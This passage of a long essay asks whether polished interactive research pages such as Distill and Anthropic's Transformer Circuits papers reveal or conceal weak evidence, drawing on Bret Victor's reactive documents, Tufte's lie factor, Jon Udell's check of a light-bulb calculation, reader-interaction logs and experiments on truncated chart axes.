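# Does clear interactive writing expose weak evidence or hide it?

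## What is claimed for clear interactive writing, and what is said against it

An interactive exposition is an explanation, usually a web page, with figures that change when the reader drags a slider, picks another example or types in a number. Newspapers use the form for election results, and teachers use it for physics. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, two websites made it a way to publish research.

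Distill was an online journal that started informally in 2016 and officially in March 2017. It published peer-reviewed articles, many with interactive figures, until its volunteer editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Its closest successor is Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Since December 2021, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, have used this website to publish studies of what happens inside such models. They write there that they would once have submitted the work to Distill, but decided to publish it on their own web pages after the journal stopped.

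Advocates of clear interactive writing believe it helps people understand research, and some add that it makes mistakes easier to find. Information designers have warned for decades that a well-made graphic can leave a false impression. The disagreement matters most when the evidence is weak, meaning that the results support the stated conclusion less strongly than the text or figures suggest. Polish, the quality of the design and prose apart from the evidence, might help readers see that gap or stop them from looking for it.

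Most of the research on these two sites concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a number based on the sum. Training adjusts the weights, sometimes billions of them, until the network's outputs fit the examples. No programmer decides what any single neuron does, so the people who trained a network may not understand how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes internally.

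Interpretability researchers work largely with activations. An activation is the number a neuron produces for a given input. Researchers also compute activations for "directions", which are weighted mixtures of many neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a photograph or a place name in a sentence. Suppose one neuron has a high activation on fifty photographs full of curves. If a web page displays those photographs well, its readers will probably conclude that the neuron detects curves. To judge whether it does, they would also need to know how the neuron responds to the photographs the page leaves out.

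### An argument the reader can take apart

The idea that interactive writing could keep authors honest comes from outside machine learning. In *Explorable Explanations* (2011), the interface designer Bret Victor complained that books and websites display only the author's argument. A reader who doubts an assumption cannot try a different one, and so ends up either trusting or distrusting blindly.

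Victor proposed the "reactive document", a text with a working model underneath. His example was Proposition 21, a California ballot measure that would have added $18 to car owners' annual registration bills to fund state parks. In his version of the voter guide, the reader can change the size of the charge, who pays it and what park admission costs. The next paragraph recalculates how much money the parks would get, whether they could stay open and how many people would visit. A reader who wonders why the charge is $18 and not $10 can find out in a second or two.

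Victor based his argument about honesty on how reactive documents are built. Slogans aren't enough, because an author must supply a model to produce the numbers and let readers inspect it. He granted that some authors will always be dishonest and may use bad data or faulty reasoning, but wrote that "the faulty model is available to be examined and refuted". Authors who offer no model might suffer too, if readers learn to distrust arguments they can't explore. He also imagined the two sides of a campaign each publishing a model for readers to compare.

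His other worked example is a digital filter, a small program that weakens some of the frequencies in a sound. A textbook would print the formula for the filter's cutoff frequency and a couple of graphs. Victor lets the reader set both the cutoff and the resonance (how sharply the filter emphasises frequencies near the cutoff) and see the resulting curve for any combination. Within a few seconds, the reader can notice that the line marking the nominal cutoff doesn't line up with the peak of the curve, because the formula is only an approximation, good at high resonance and worse elsewhere. The reader can also find that the filter may become unstable at low resonance.

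Here a manipulable figure, one in which the reader can change an input and see the result, does expose an overstated claim. But it does so because Victor chose to draw the nominal frequency and the actual response on the same axes. A figure with only the response curve would have moved just as smoothly, but it would not have shown the gap between them.

Five years later, Victor was unhappy with what other people had made of the idea. In a February 2016 note on the website of Dynamicland, his research project, he distinguished teaching from convincing. A textbook presents accepted truth for the reader to absorb. Victor considers that reader passive, however much they click, and he thinks the illustrations in such works can be toys because nobody intends to scrutinize them. But when an author presents a contested idea, the reader has to judge it. Victor had been reading a physicist's book on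 an unorthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics, and he wanted to be persuaded by using working models to try to refute the theory and failing.

The note contains a test that he had put to Nicky Case, who makes playable explanations for the web. Can a reader who plays with your model learn something you don't already know? Could a reader use it to argue against your position? An interactive figure passes only if some setting of its controls could produce a result that counts against its author's position. A slider that runs through five illustrations of the same conclusion fails, and so does a gallery in which the author has picked every example.

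Victor used his term "explorable explanation" to mean a written argument backed by models that the reader can inspect and change. In a postscript from February 2024, he wrote that people now use it for any article with interactive pictures. He recommended Distill to his readers, but said that almost all articles in this style, including Distill's, are pedagogical, which was never quite what he was after. He had wanted authors to convince and readers to rebut by modifying the models. By the time he wrote the postscript, he had given up on the computer screen as the place for that kind of discussion.

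His description fits the tutorials Distill published at its launch. It is a poorer fit for the new research Distill also published, or for the Transformer Circuits papers, whose authors make disputed claims about how networks work. Those authors are trying to convince readers, so it seems fair to hold their figures to his standard.

### Research debt

Distill founders Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then both at Google Brain, worried instead about how much work it takes to keep up with a field. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), published two days after the journal's launch, compares reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain that every generation makes taller. They argue that people treat the climb as a rite of passage, when better explanations could make it easier. Research debt is their term for a field's unfinished work of digesting and explaining ideas. Distillation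 means doing this work, by reworking ideas as well as describing them.

Their economic argument rests on what they call interpretive labor, the effort of getting an idea from one person to another. An author can do this work by explaining carefully, or leave readers to do it by puzzling things out. If N people all need to follow one another's work, each puts an effort a into explaining, which stays the same however many people read the explanation, and an effort b into understanding each colleague. The total effort per person therefore grows like a + bN.

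To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each person takes 10 hours to explain their own work and 2 hours to understand the work of each of 50 colleagues, for a total of 110 hours. If everyone instead spends 30 hours explaining, and this halves the time needed to understand each colleague's work, the total falls to 80 hours per person. The gain grows with the audience. Olah and Carter note that Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in total.

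A clear account lowers b in the formula whether the result is sound or mistaken, so clarity also helps mistakes reach more people with less effort. The essay's argument about effort therefore gives no reason to expect fewer errors, though this isn't an objection to the essay on its own terms.

Olah and Carter remark in passing that if we can't explain an idea well, that is often a sign that we don't understand it as well as we could. This check happens while the author is writing, before anyone else has read the work. The journal's editors later gave an example in Distill (2018), a review of the journal's first year. For an article on momentum, a technique that speeds up training, Gabriel Goh turned his way of thinking about it into a working figure. While building the figure, he found places where his thinking was incomplete, and momentum changed the mathematics of the problem in ways that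 surprised him. This is decent evidence that clear interactive writing can help authors find gaps in their own thinking. It doesn't show that an idea is right whenever it can be explained well, since many wrong ideas are easy to explain.

Olah and Carter's other remark is in a footnote about why researchers explain things badly. They say some have perverse incentives, especially if the work isn't very interesting or isn't reproducible "and you want to obscure that". On this view, unclear writing helps researchers hide weak results, and a norm of clear writing would prevent that. But Olah and Carter mostly set this explanation aside. In their experience, such motives don't much influence good researchers, and the problem is that nobody rewards them for explaining.

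Concern about rewards first led Olah to the idea of research debt. In a farewell post on his personal blog, colah (2017), he described a long-running insecurity about whether explaining other people's discoveries counted as real work, and called the idea his response to it. The essay on research debt argues mainly for understanding and for the people who produce it. Only one sentence and a footnote in the essay support the claim that clear writing catches errors.

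### What Distill promised, and what it asked of authors

Carter and Olah (2017), in their launch announcement for *Distill*, also put human understanding first. The physicist Michael Nielsen, a member of the journal's steering committee, made a bolder promise. In a post published the same day, Nielsen (2017) wrote that "readers" was no longer a sufficient word. Users of an article would work directly with machine-learning models, changing them, trying out different hypotheses and seeing the results at once. He called this an ideal. If every article had met it, Distill would have passed much of Victor's test, because readers could have tried hypotheses that the author would dislike.

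The journal's rules were more explicit about error than its founding essay was. Distill told authors that it reviewed whether an article advanced the field's discussion, communicated outstandingly well, and had scientific integrity. For integrity, authors had to report results accurately, make sure the high-level description matched them, and be open about weaknesses. This is close to a rule against weak evidence, since it covers differences between what an experiment found and what a reader takes away.

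Distill's worksheet for reviewers turned these aims into scores from 1 to 5. It has five scored questions on communication and five on correctness and integrity. The second set includes whether the article supports its claims, whether it examines its own limitations and how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results. The worksheet lists interactive diagrams alongside precise explanation, notebooks (pages of code that a reader can run in the browser) and open-source code as examples of what would help with falsifying, so the editors did think an interactive figure could help prove an author wrong.

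Distill's procedures were also unusually open. Reviewers commented on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems in threads called issues, and Distill made the whole exchange public when it published an article. Afterwards any reader could open a new issue. If the author didn't address a significant one, the journal might display it in the article's margin. In 2019 the editors also published a discussion of one contested paper.

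It is harder to say how well the system caught mistakes. The formal rules came late, and the editors reviewed articles informally until then. They also spent dozens of hours coaching some of the authors whose work they then had to accept or reject. When the journal announced that it was stopping, the team wrote that it wasn't clear how well peer review catches errors (Distill, 2021). They thought most papers would do better self-published, with serious review for the important and controversial ones.

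The Anthropic researchers self-published their work and added another argument for interactive figures. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note from March 2024, Olah and Jermyn warn against summary statistics in a young field like interpretability, because a single number hides most of what is going on and nobody yet knows which numbers to trust. For example, their own team had tested a change to a method for extracting features. The statistics looked promising, but when the researchers inspected the features, they saw that the statistics were misleading. Interactive displays let people look at large amounts of data without reducing it to summary statistics.

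This is a stronger claim than anything in *Research Debt*, because here looking overturned a conclusion. But it was the researchers themselves who looked, and they had access to every feature. Olah and Jermyn also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". They guard against this by looking for patterns too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the method, and they admit that some striking pictures of what a network attends to mostly reflect the input photograph.

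### The designers' warning

Darrell Huff, a freelance magazine writer, popularized the case against persuasive graphics in 1954 with *How to Lie with Statistics*. Two of the tricks he describes change only the drawing and leave every printed number correct. One cuts away the empty space at the bottom of a line chart, so that a 10 percent rise in national income looks steep instead of modest. The other compares two wages, one twice the other, by drawing two money bags, one twice as tall as the other. The taller bag is also twice as wide, so it covers four times the area, and as a solid object it would hold eight times as much.

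The statistician Edward Tufte later proposed a way to measure such distortion. datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor*, a page in Michael Friendly's online gallery of charts, quotes the principle behind it: the size of a number on the page "should be directly proportional to the quantities represented". The lie factor measures how far a chart departs from that:

lie factor = size of the effect shown in the graphic ÷ size of the effect in the data

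Tufte's best-known example is a *New York Times* chart of fuel-economy standards for cars. The standard rose from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, an increase of 53 percent. The artist drew the standards as lines across a road running towards the horizon, and the lines grew from 0.6 to 5.3 inches, an increase of 783 percent. Dividing 783 by 53 gives a lie factor of 14.8. A chart drawn in proportion would have a lie factor of 1.

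In *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, a post on Tufte's website, Lebedev (2001) objected that the lie factor should be calculated by dividing the ratios, not the percentage increases. In the fuel-economy chart, the data grew by a factor of 1.53 and the lines by a factor of 8.83, which makes the exaggeration 5.78. His strongest example is a quantity that goes from 1 to 1.01 on a chart where it appears to double. Tufte's method gives a lie factor of 100 and Lebedev's gives 1.98. Another reader replied that the right method depends on what one means by the size of an effect, and that Tufte gets to define the measure because he invented it. By either method, the fuel-economy chart greatly exaggerates the change in the data.

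Errors in how a chart is drawn are easy to catch. In *How Charts Lie* (2019), Alberto Cairo, a designer and journalist who teaches at the University of Miami, gives more attention to charts that are accurate but limited. He opens with the county map of the 2016 US presidential election. About 80 percent of its surface is Republican red, although Donald Trump won 46.1 percent of the popular vote and Hillary Clinton won 48.2 percent. The map correctly shows the territory each candidate won, but people use it to make claims about how many voters supported them.

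Cairo's next case is a chart of the US murder rate that the economist Paul Krugman published in early 2018 to show that there was no crime wave. The chart showed a real long-term decline, but it stopped at 2014, and the rate rose in each of the next three years. Cairo attributes the omission to carelessness, which he generally suspects more often than malice. The motive makes little difference to readers, who can't tell from the chart alone that three years are missing.

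Most of the failings on Cairo's list are like this. Ceccarello, in *Misleading charts*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, counts five: bad design, dubious data, insufficient data, concealed uncertainty and misleading patterns. A ruler finds only some of them. To catch the rest, a reader has to know something that the author didn't put on the page. (Psychologists have since measured how far distorted charts move people's judgements.)

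An interactive figure should help with this because it can show more than one view of the data. But the author still chooses which quantities get a slider, each slider's range and starting value, and which examples readers can select. Everything else is fixed in the program. Critics of computer simulation made this point well before Distill existed. In The American Prospect in 1994, Paul Starr described playing the city-planning game *SimCity* with his eleven-year-old daughter and railing at what he took to be a built-in bias against mixing homes and businesses. "It's just the way the game works," she told him. He had heard almost the same words at the White House from a colleague on the Clinton health plan, about the simulation that would probably be used to estimate the plan's cost.

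Sherry Turkle of MIT extended the criticism in The American Prospect three years later. She had watched a thirteen-year-old play *SimLife* confidently while ignoring a central term he didn't understand. She had also heard an MIT physicist worry about students who buy simulations and never build them. If the assumptions were flawed, he said, the students "wouldn't even know where or how to look for the problem". Other physicists there disagreed, saying that a student who can run thousands of curves gets a feeling for the data that nobody could get before. Turkle thought both sides were right. She also noticed that "transparent" had changed meaning. Computer users in 1980 meant that they could open the machine and see how it worked, whereas Macintosh users meant that they could see how to make it work. Victor's argument requires a page to be transparent in the 1980 sense, which a slider doesn't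 guarantee.

Starr's story also partly supports Victor, because Starr came to suspect the bias by playing the game. He already had opinions about cities, tried to move the model in a direction he cared about, and saw the results go against him. But his daughter played the same game and accepted its rules.

### From a reader's doubt to a correction

For an interactive page to expose an error, a whole sequence of events has to take place:

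1. Readers understand what the page claims.
2. Some of them test the part that is wrong.
3. They notice that something is off.
4. They report it.
5. The authors or the publisher display the report where later readers will see it.

Clear prose helps most with understanding, and *Research Debt* is convincing on that point. But the evidence suggests that few readers test what they read. Distill's editors counted over 6,000 readers who had opened the notebooks attached to some articles, about 3 percent of those articles' viewers. *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, by Gregor Aisch, reports that some 15 percent of readers clicked a prominent button in a couple of *New York Times* graphics. Even a reader who opens a notebook may only press "run" and look at the result.

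Small numbers can be enough, as one of Aisch's cases shows. He and his colleagues published charts of right-wing and far-right election results in 20 European countries, with tooltips, small labels that appear under the cursor, giving party names and vote shares. Readers in many countries checked the entries and found so many mistakes that the graphic set what Aisch calls a sad record for corrections. He is sure that none of the errors would have been found without the tooltips. This is the advocates' best direct evidence, though it comes from a single newspaper graphic. It also suggests that readers need something to compare a chart with before they can notice its errors. These readers already knew the parties in their own countries, but hardly anyone knows beforehand what a given neuron ought to do. In interpretability, the comparison usually has to come from a baseline, which shows what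 a method yields when the claimed effect is absent. Readers can use a baseline only if the page includes one or somebody runs it.

Whether faults are reported and shown to readers depends more on institutions than on design. The contributions that Distill's editors listed in 2018 were typo fixes, thorough editing passes and discussions with authors. These were welcome, but none overturned a claim. When somebody does find a serious fault, the authors may correct the publication or attach a notice to it, or other people may publish a rebuttal elsewhere, in the form of an argument or experiment. Specialists will probably hear of a rebuttal, but a student who finds the original page through a search engine may not.

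The table shows how these steps combine for a hypothetical page with one error and 10,000 readers. The 3 percent is Distill's figure for notebooks, and the other shares are invented.

| What the reader does | Share of those still in the running | Readers left |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the page | all | 10,000 |
| Opens the working figure or its code | 3 in 100 | 300 |
| Tries a setting that bears on the error | 1 in 20 | 15 |
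| Notices that something is wrong | 1 in 3 | 5 |
| Reports it | 2 in 5 | 2 |

Each reader thus has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding and reporting the error. The chance that a given reader doesn't is 0.9998, and the chance that none of the 10,000 does is 0.9998 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.14. So the chance that at least one reader reports the error is about 86 percent. With 500 readers it would be less than 10 percent, so errors on popular pages are more likely to be reported than errors on obscure ones. The calculation assumes that readers fail independently of one another. If they all learned the subject from the same sources and try the same obvious settings, the true figure is lower.

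The other 9,995 or so readers don't notice the error. About 3,500 people have to read the page before there is an even chance of at least one report, and a correction that follows will help later readers much more than those who have already left. If the page is clear and attractive, the early readers may well remember its conclusion better than they would have remembered a dull paper's. An interactive article can therefore convince its typical reader of an error even while exposing that error to its field.

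All of this assumes that some control on the page is relevant to the fault. If none is, the share in the table's third row is zero, and having more readers won't help. Someone may still find the mistake by reading the prose closely, working through the code or running a new experiment, but the interactive figure won't have helped them find it.

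## Ten Brighter Ideas: a reader checks an interactive argument

Ten Brighter Ideas, from 2010, was Bret Victor's early prototype of a reactive document. He based it on a pamphlet by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. One claim in the pamphlet was that if every US household installed one compact fluorescent bulb, the electricity saved would replace a nuclear reactor. Victor turned this into a sentence with adjustable numbers. At the starting values, 100 percent of households replace one bulb at random and save 11.6 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) a year, as much as 1.5 nuclear reactors or 9.5 coal plants produce. The reader can lower the share of households to 20 percent, which cuts the saving to a fifth, then raise the number of bulbs to five, which brings it back to 11.6.

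Victor also let readers edit the model's source code and follow links to the primary sources for all its data. He expected hurried readers of such documents to skim, casual readers to read the text as it stood, curious readers to adjust the author's scenarios, and the most engaged readers to invent their own. In 2012, one reader tried to refute the sentence about light bulbs.

### Udell's check

Jon Udell, a technology writer, admired Victor's work and was holding up Ten Brighter Ideas as a model for public debate about energy. The figure of 11.6 TWh made him pause, so he worked it out for himself. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

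energy saved = households × bulbs per household × watts saved per bulb × hours of use

Udell assumed that 111 million households each swapped one 75-watt bulb for a 25-watt one, saving 50 watts per household. He also assumed that each bulb burned for half of each day, which he entered as 180 hours a year. He got 999 gigawatt-hours, or about 1 terawatt-hour. Udell said the page was off by a factor of about 1,000 and looked for the reason.

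Victor had left his constants in the page's HTML, where anyone could read them. One of them, the annual output of US nuclear plants, was 796.488 × 10¹². The spreadsheet Victor cited listed 798,854,585 megawatt-hours for 2009. Udell guessed that the exponent should have been 9 instead of 12. He then checked whether 800 million megawatt-hours was plausible, and was satisfied when he found that it was about a quarter of the world's nuclear output. By his calculation, each household would have to replace 1,000 bulbs to displace one reactor. He thought the mistake was Victor's but acknowledged that it could be his own.

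A commenter then pointed out that half of each day for a year is 4,380 hours. Udell had mistakenly used half the number of days in a year as the number of hours. Someone in the thread tried 2,000 hours, got about 11 TWh and said the page's figure checked out. Udell's post now has the note "Wince. (See comments.)" after the prediction.

Udell had made other mistakes that nobody in the comments mentioned. His own result was about a twelfth of 11.6 TWh, so the missing factor of 1,000 he thought he had found didn't follow even from his numbers. The constant he wanted to change was correct. A megawatt-hour is a million watt-hours, so the spreadsheet's total is 799 × 10¹² watt-hours, within 0.3 percent of Victor's number. And a constant for nuclear output should affect only the conversion into reactors, not the 11.6 TWh that had bothered him.

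The thread's defence of the page was loose too. The table keeps Udell's households and watts and changes only the hours.

| Hours of use a year | Where the number comes from | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Udell's slip | 1.0 TWh |
| 2,000 | the thread's second try | 11.1 TWh |
| 2,090 | what it takes to match Victor's page | 11.6 TWh |
| 4,380 | half of each day, as Udell intended | 24.3 TWh |

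Nobody gave a reason for choosing 2,000 hours. If Udell's other numbers are right, the average bulb would have to burn for 5.7 hours a day to produce the page's figure. A sceptic might well doubt that, since many bulbs are in cupboards and spare rooms, but nobody raised it before the discussion ended. The exchange showed that Victor's page hadn't made a thousandfold error, but it didn't establish that the claim was right.

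The sliders played no part in this. The saving is proportional to both adjustable numbers, so halving the households halves the result whether the hidden constants are right or wrong. No setting would have looked suspicious. Udell started checking because the page printed a number he could recompute. The constants and the spreadsheet gave him something specific to dispute and let anyone else check his objection. His own sum was the faulty one, and because he had written it out in a single line, a stranger could see what was wrong with it. Victor had argued that openness lets others refute a faulty model in this way.

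About two years after the prototype, Udell used its source code and mistakenly thought he had found a weakness. A commenter showed with ordinary arithmetic that his criticism was wrong, and Victor had nothing to correct. Udell left his calculation in place above the note, so a hurried reader could still think the page was wrong.

### When moving a control reveals an error

In Victor's digital-filter figure, by contrast, moving the controls reveals that the stated cutoff frequency is only approximate. The accompanying text recommends this design mainly because one coefficient sets the cutoff frequency and another independently sets the resonance, whereas in most filters the coefficients depend on both. By changing one setting and watching the other property, a reader can discover that the independence isn't strict. Victor suggests that the claim of independence might be marketing-speak, though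 it is fairly accurate when the frequency coefficient is between about 0.3 and 0.5. An engineer could use that knowledge to decide whether to run the filter at a higher sampling rate.

The filter figure can do this because a digital filter is mathematical. The program computes the filter's true response, so Victor could draw it next to the approximate claim. No program can compute how long Americans leave their lights on. That has to be measured, and readers can't find the correct value by moving a slider. In machine-learning articles, a figure that runs a small network in the browser is like the filter figure, because it computes what the network does. A claim about how people will use a system is more like the one about light bulbs, because it depends on measurement.

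Some models combine the two. Early in 2016, the *New York Times* published a calculator for the Republican primaries, which Gregor Aisch describes in his defence of interactive graphics. It started from an estimate of each candidate's average result and simulated 100 random outcomes using each state's exact rules for allocating delegates. It showed that Donald Trump could stay on track for the nomination without huge margins of victory, which was surprising at the time. But the journalists also showed a scenario in which Marco Rubio won, and let readers set up their own. Since the journalists knew the rules but had to guess the votes, it made sense to put the sliders on the votes. Readers could overturn the conclusion by moving these sliders, which they couldn't do with the light-bulb sliders.

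For plain facts, Victor proposed a simpler aid that shows search results beside the phrase a reader selects. His example was an advocacy text, with figures from 2004, which stated that California led the nation in installed wind capacity. The search results show that Texas and Iowa have since passed it. This check needs no model, only an outside source close enough to the text that a lazy reader will look at it.

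### How many readers use the controls

By 2016, some newspaper designers doubted that readers wanted controls. Archie Tse, deputy graphics editor of the *New York Times*, gave a talk called "Why We Are Doing Fewer Interactives". According to The Mario Blog's *Interactive graphics* (2016), Tse said readers just want to scroll, and if you ask them to do anything else, "something spectacular has to happen". He told designers to assume nobody would ever see a tooltip. According to Storybench's *What history can tell us about the future of interactive journalism*, Aisch argued the opposite at that year's conferences, calling for work that gets its value from being interactive.

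A claim also began to circulate that 85 percent of visitors to the *Times* website ignored interactive graphics altogether. It was based on Aisch's own count of button clicks, which he had mentioned in a talk. The figure then appeared in another talk, in an article on Medium and finally on the design site FastCo.Design. By then, not clicking a button was being reported as ignoring the graphics. The original count is useful, but it covers very few graphics and doesn't measure how many people looked at them.

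Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) released better data with *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles*, including logs of more than 50,000 reading sessions. They extended Idyll, a language for writing interactive articles, to record how far readers scrolled, how long they stayed and every change they made to a variable on the page. Then they used it on three articles that the authors promoted on social media. Conlen's doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021), gives detailed results. The figures below are for desktop readers, because the phone versions left out many of the controls.

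| Article | Median time on page | A popular control | A less popular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics*, about musical rhythm | 86 seconds | 85% played the beats, with a median of 16 interactions | 54% used the links in the text that played them |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | 116 seconds | about 45% clicked for details of an algorithm | at least half never touched the slider |
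| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | 78 seconds | median of 42 tuning adjustments | 2% changed the beat-frequency playback |

These readers were quite active, and nearly a quarter of them tuned all six strings of the virtual guitar. But they mostly used the controls that were central to the story, and seldom used the ones that would have let them test a detail.

The slider in the guide to dimensionality reduction is the study's closest equivalent to one of Victor's adjustable assumptions. Dimensionality reduction takes items that have many measurements each and plots them as points on a flat picture. In this guide the items were artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, and the slider changed how they were arranged. Many readers who tried it just dragged it to the far end. Only about 5 percent alternated between moving the slider and looking at individual artworks, which Conlen took as a sign that most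 weren't examining its effects. A similar share of Distill readers, 3 percent, opened the notebooks.

An author can probably get more readers to use a control by building the story around it, but the author then also chooses which assumption most readers will test.

The study is limited as evidence about finding errors. All three articles were tutorials on uncontroversial subjects, and nobody had planted a mistake in them. The logs record movements, which readers may make without thinking. They can also leave out serious scrutiny. Udell did his checking in the page source, a spreadsheet and a search engine, and software like Conlen's would have recorded almost none of it.

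In *Storytelling in information visualizations* (2015), Boy and colleagues tested whether a short introductory story leads people to explore an interactive chart more. They ran three field experiments on a popular news site and a gallery of visualizations. Some visitors saw a story before the chart and others saw only the chart. The researchers timed the visits and counted meaningful clicks and hovers. According to Sarma and Kay's summary in *Tell don't just show*, visitors who got the story stayed slightly longer but didn't interact more with the chart.

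Sarma and Kay then measured what people remembered. They made 16 versions of four professional visualizations, with and without explanatory text in a fixed order, and with and without controls for exploring the data. Paid online workers looked at a version and answered ten true-or-false questions. Explanatory text raised the chance of a correct answer by about 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6.1 to 14.3). The controls raised it by 2.3 points (−1.4 to 6.0), so they may have had no effect.

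The study tested whether readers remember facts, but not whether they notice false ones. Sarma and Kay acknowledge that controls may have other benefits, such as letting sceptical readers inspect the data. Still, the controls did little to change what people remembered, which is awkward for anyone who relies on interaction to protect the ordinary reader.

### What the controls cost, and what they used to signal

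Ned Gulley, who responded to Victor's work in 2012, complained that such pieces were expensive to make and that there was only one Bret Victor. Newspapers had the same problem with expense. Martin Stabe, interactive editor at the *Financial Times*, wrote in a piece quoted by The Mario Blog that getting a graphic to work on every device meant writing and testing custom code, "a slow and expensive undertaking".

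Distill warned prospective authors that writing and illustrating an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. On some early articles, the volunteer editors put in another 50 hours or more, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. They had founded the journal on the theory that researchers would produce more such articles if they counted as real publications. By the time they stopped in 2021, the editors no longer believed that. They thought the main bottleneck was the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill the articles required.

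Better software had already begun to reduce the work. Conlen's Fidyll system turns one source file into an interactive article, a slideshow, a video and a printable document. In three trial articles, it required on average 88 percent less markup, excluding the article's text, than writing the interactive versions separately in Idyll, though someone still had to program the graphics.

AI has since taken over much of the programming. Neuronpedia is a website where people browse the internal features of language models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in an April 2026 post there, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that building an interpretability tool often takes just a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt. They were now more concerned about finding and organizing everything people were building, and launched a crowdsourced index to help.

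The same post announces a visualizer for a small OpenAI model trained on Python code. Readers can hover over a neuron to see what it responds to and how it connects to other parts of the network. A language model writes the labels. Existing labelling tools had produced descriptions as vague as "snippets of code", so the team wrote one for Python. They also simplified the sample programs displayed, because words that weren't in the model's training data gave uninterpretable results. Both choices seem reasonable, but they also make the network look easier to understand. Someone who only hovers over neurons can't tell how much of the clarity comes from the network and how much from the display. Lin and colleagues warn above the links that the work "has not yet been fully validated".

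When a polished article took 100 hours, the polish was some evidence that the author had thought about the subject, because few people would spend that long illustrating something they had barely considered. It didn't show that the result was right. To use invented numbers, suppose careful authors polish 60 percent of their articles, careless authors polish 10 percent, and both groups write equally many. Then 86 percent of polished articles come from careful authors. If easier tools raise the two rates to 90 and 50 percent, careful authors produce more polished articles than before, but their share of all polished articles falls to 64 percent. The share falls whenever the careless authors' rate grows by a larger factor than the careful authors' rate, which is likely when the tools mainly save effort.

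Checking is also getting easier. Lin and colleagues describe software by Zach Goldfine that helps an AI coding agent repeat published interpretability experiments on other models. Goldfine had used it for a draft replication, across six open models, of an Anthropic paper on how language models represent emotions. The Neuronpedia team was still awaiting comparisons with replications done by hand, so it is too early to know how far to trust the results. Simpler checks require less trust. An AI model could have redone Udell's sum in seconds and would probably have detected that he had mixed up days and hours. But it would have needed the constants and the link to the spreadsheet that Udell had, and many polished figures are published without either.

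## Experiments on charts, images and easy prose

Unlike Jon Udell with the light-bulb figure, most readers don't work numbers out for themselves. To learn how presentation affects readers, researchers give different groups the same information with an honest or a distorted chart, with or without a picture, or in easy or difficult prose.

Most of these experiments measure belief by asking participants to rate how convincing, trustworthy or large something seems. Only a few plant a fault and count how many participants find it. The two measures can give different results, because a reader may have good reason to trust a page more, and a suspicious reader may not know what is wrong with it. Nearly all the participants were students or paid online workers, so the results may not apply to specialists judging work in their own field.

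### Distorted charts

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey and colleagues (2015) tested four distortions that designers had long warned about. A bar chart had a truncated axis, with a scale that started above zero. A bubble chart misrepresented quantities through the areas of its bubbles. A line chart had altered proportions, which changed how steep the trend looked. The fourth chart had an inverted vertical axis, so a rise looked like a fall. Ezera (2016), writing for the chart-software company Infogram, reports that 330 people took part and that the distortions led to major misreadings.

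Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019), in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, repeated the truncated-axis test with 300 online workers. Each participant saw a bar chart of access to safe drinking water in two invented towns and rated how much better off one town was, from 1 ("slightly better") to 5 ("substantially better"). With the full axis, the difference looked negligible. Truncating the axis raised the average rating by 1.2 points, and a quarter of those who saw that version chose the top answer. The effect size agreed with the original estimate.

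The replication also tested a simple interactive chart. Holding down a control changed it smoothly from one scale to the other, and letting go changed it back.

| What people saw | Average rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full axis only | 1.61 | 1.41 to 1.84 |
| Truncated axis only | 2.81 | 2.61 to 3.04 |
| Full axis first, truncated on pressing | 2.12 | 1.92 to 2.35 |
| Truncated axis first, full on pressing | 1.88 | 1.68 to 2.11 |

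Both interactive versions had lower averages than the truncated axis alone, but the planned statistical test confirmed the improvement only for the version that began with the truncated axis. Ritchie and colleagues had expected starting with the honest view to work better. They also required each participant to use the control before answering the question. On an ordinary web page, many people would never press it, and any of them who started with the truncated axis would see only that view.

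A small laboratory study suggests how the control could backfire. Twenty students, five for each version, judged ten written claims, two of which described a small difference as a large one. These misleading claims fooled two of the five students who had only the truncated axis, three of the five who started with the full axis and could zoom in, and nobody in the other two groups. The counts prove little with groups this small, but the students' comments are more useful. Some who were fooled trusted the zoomed-in view more because it showed exact numbers or changes between bars, and they assumed that the more detailed view was more accurate.

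The full axis had a drawback too. One claim, charted with real data from 2009, was that US output had fallen rapidly in a recession. Three of the five students who saw only the full axis said the chart definitely didn't support this, because a fall that matters a great deal to an economy is barely visible beside its total size.

People can read a chart's numbers correctly and still get a false impression. In *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019), Correll, Bertini and Franconeri tested bar charts, line charts and charts with a visible break in the axis. Truncating the axis made differences look bigger across these designs, even when people reported the values accurately. A tooltip with the exact figure may therefore protect readers less than its designer hopes.

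Other results are less alarming. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to a normal or a truncated line chart of a rising trend, in one of two contexts. Truncation did not significantly affect people's opinions of the trend or their estimates of the increase. Only the context changed their opinions. Perhaps a truncated axis has most influence when people have no other information, as with drinking water in two imaginary towns.

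The harm also depends on what question the reader is trying to answer. In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) set tasks with right answers instead of asking for impressions. Participants compared profits in pairs of months. In a made-up example, April's profit grows from 50 to 70 in a year and May's from 40 to 50, so April has both the larger difference (20 against 10) and the faster growth (40 percent against 25).

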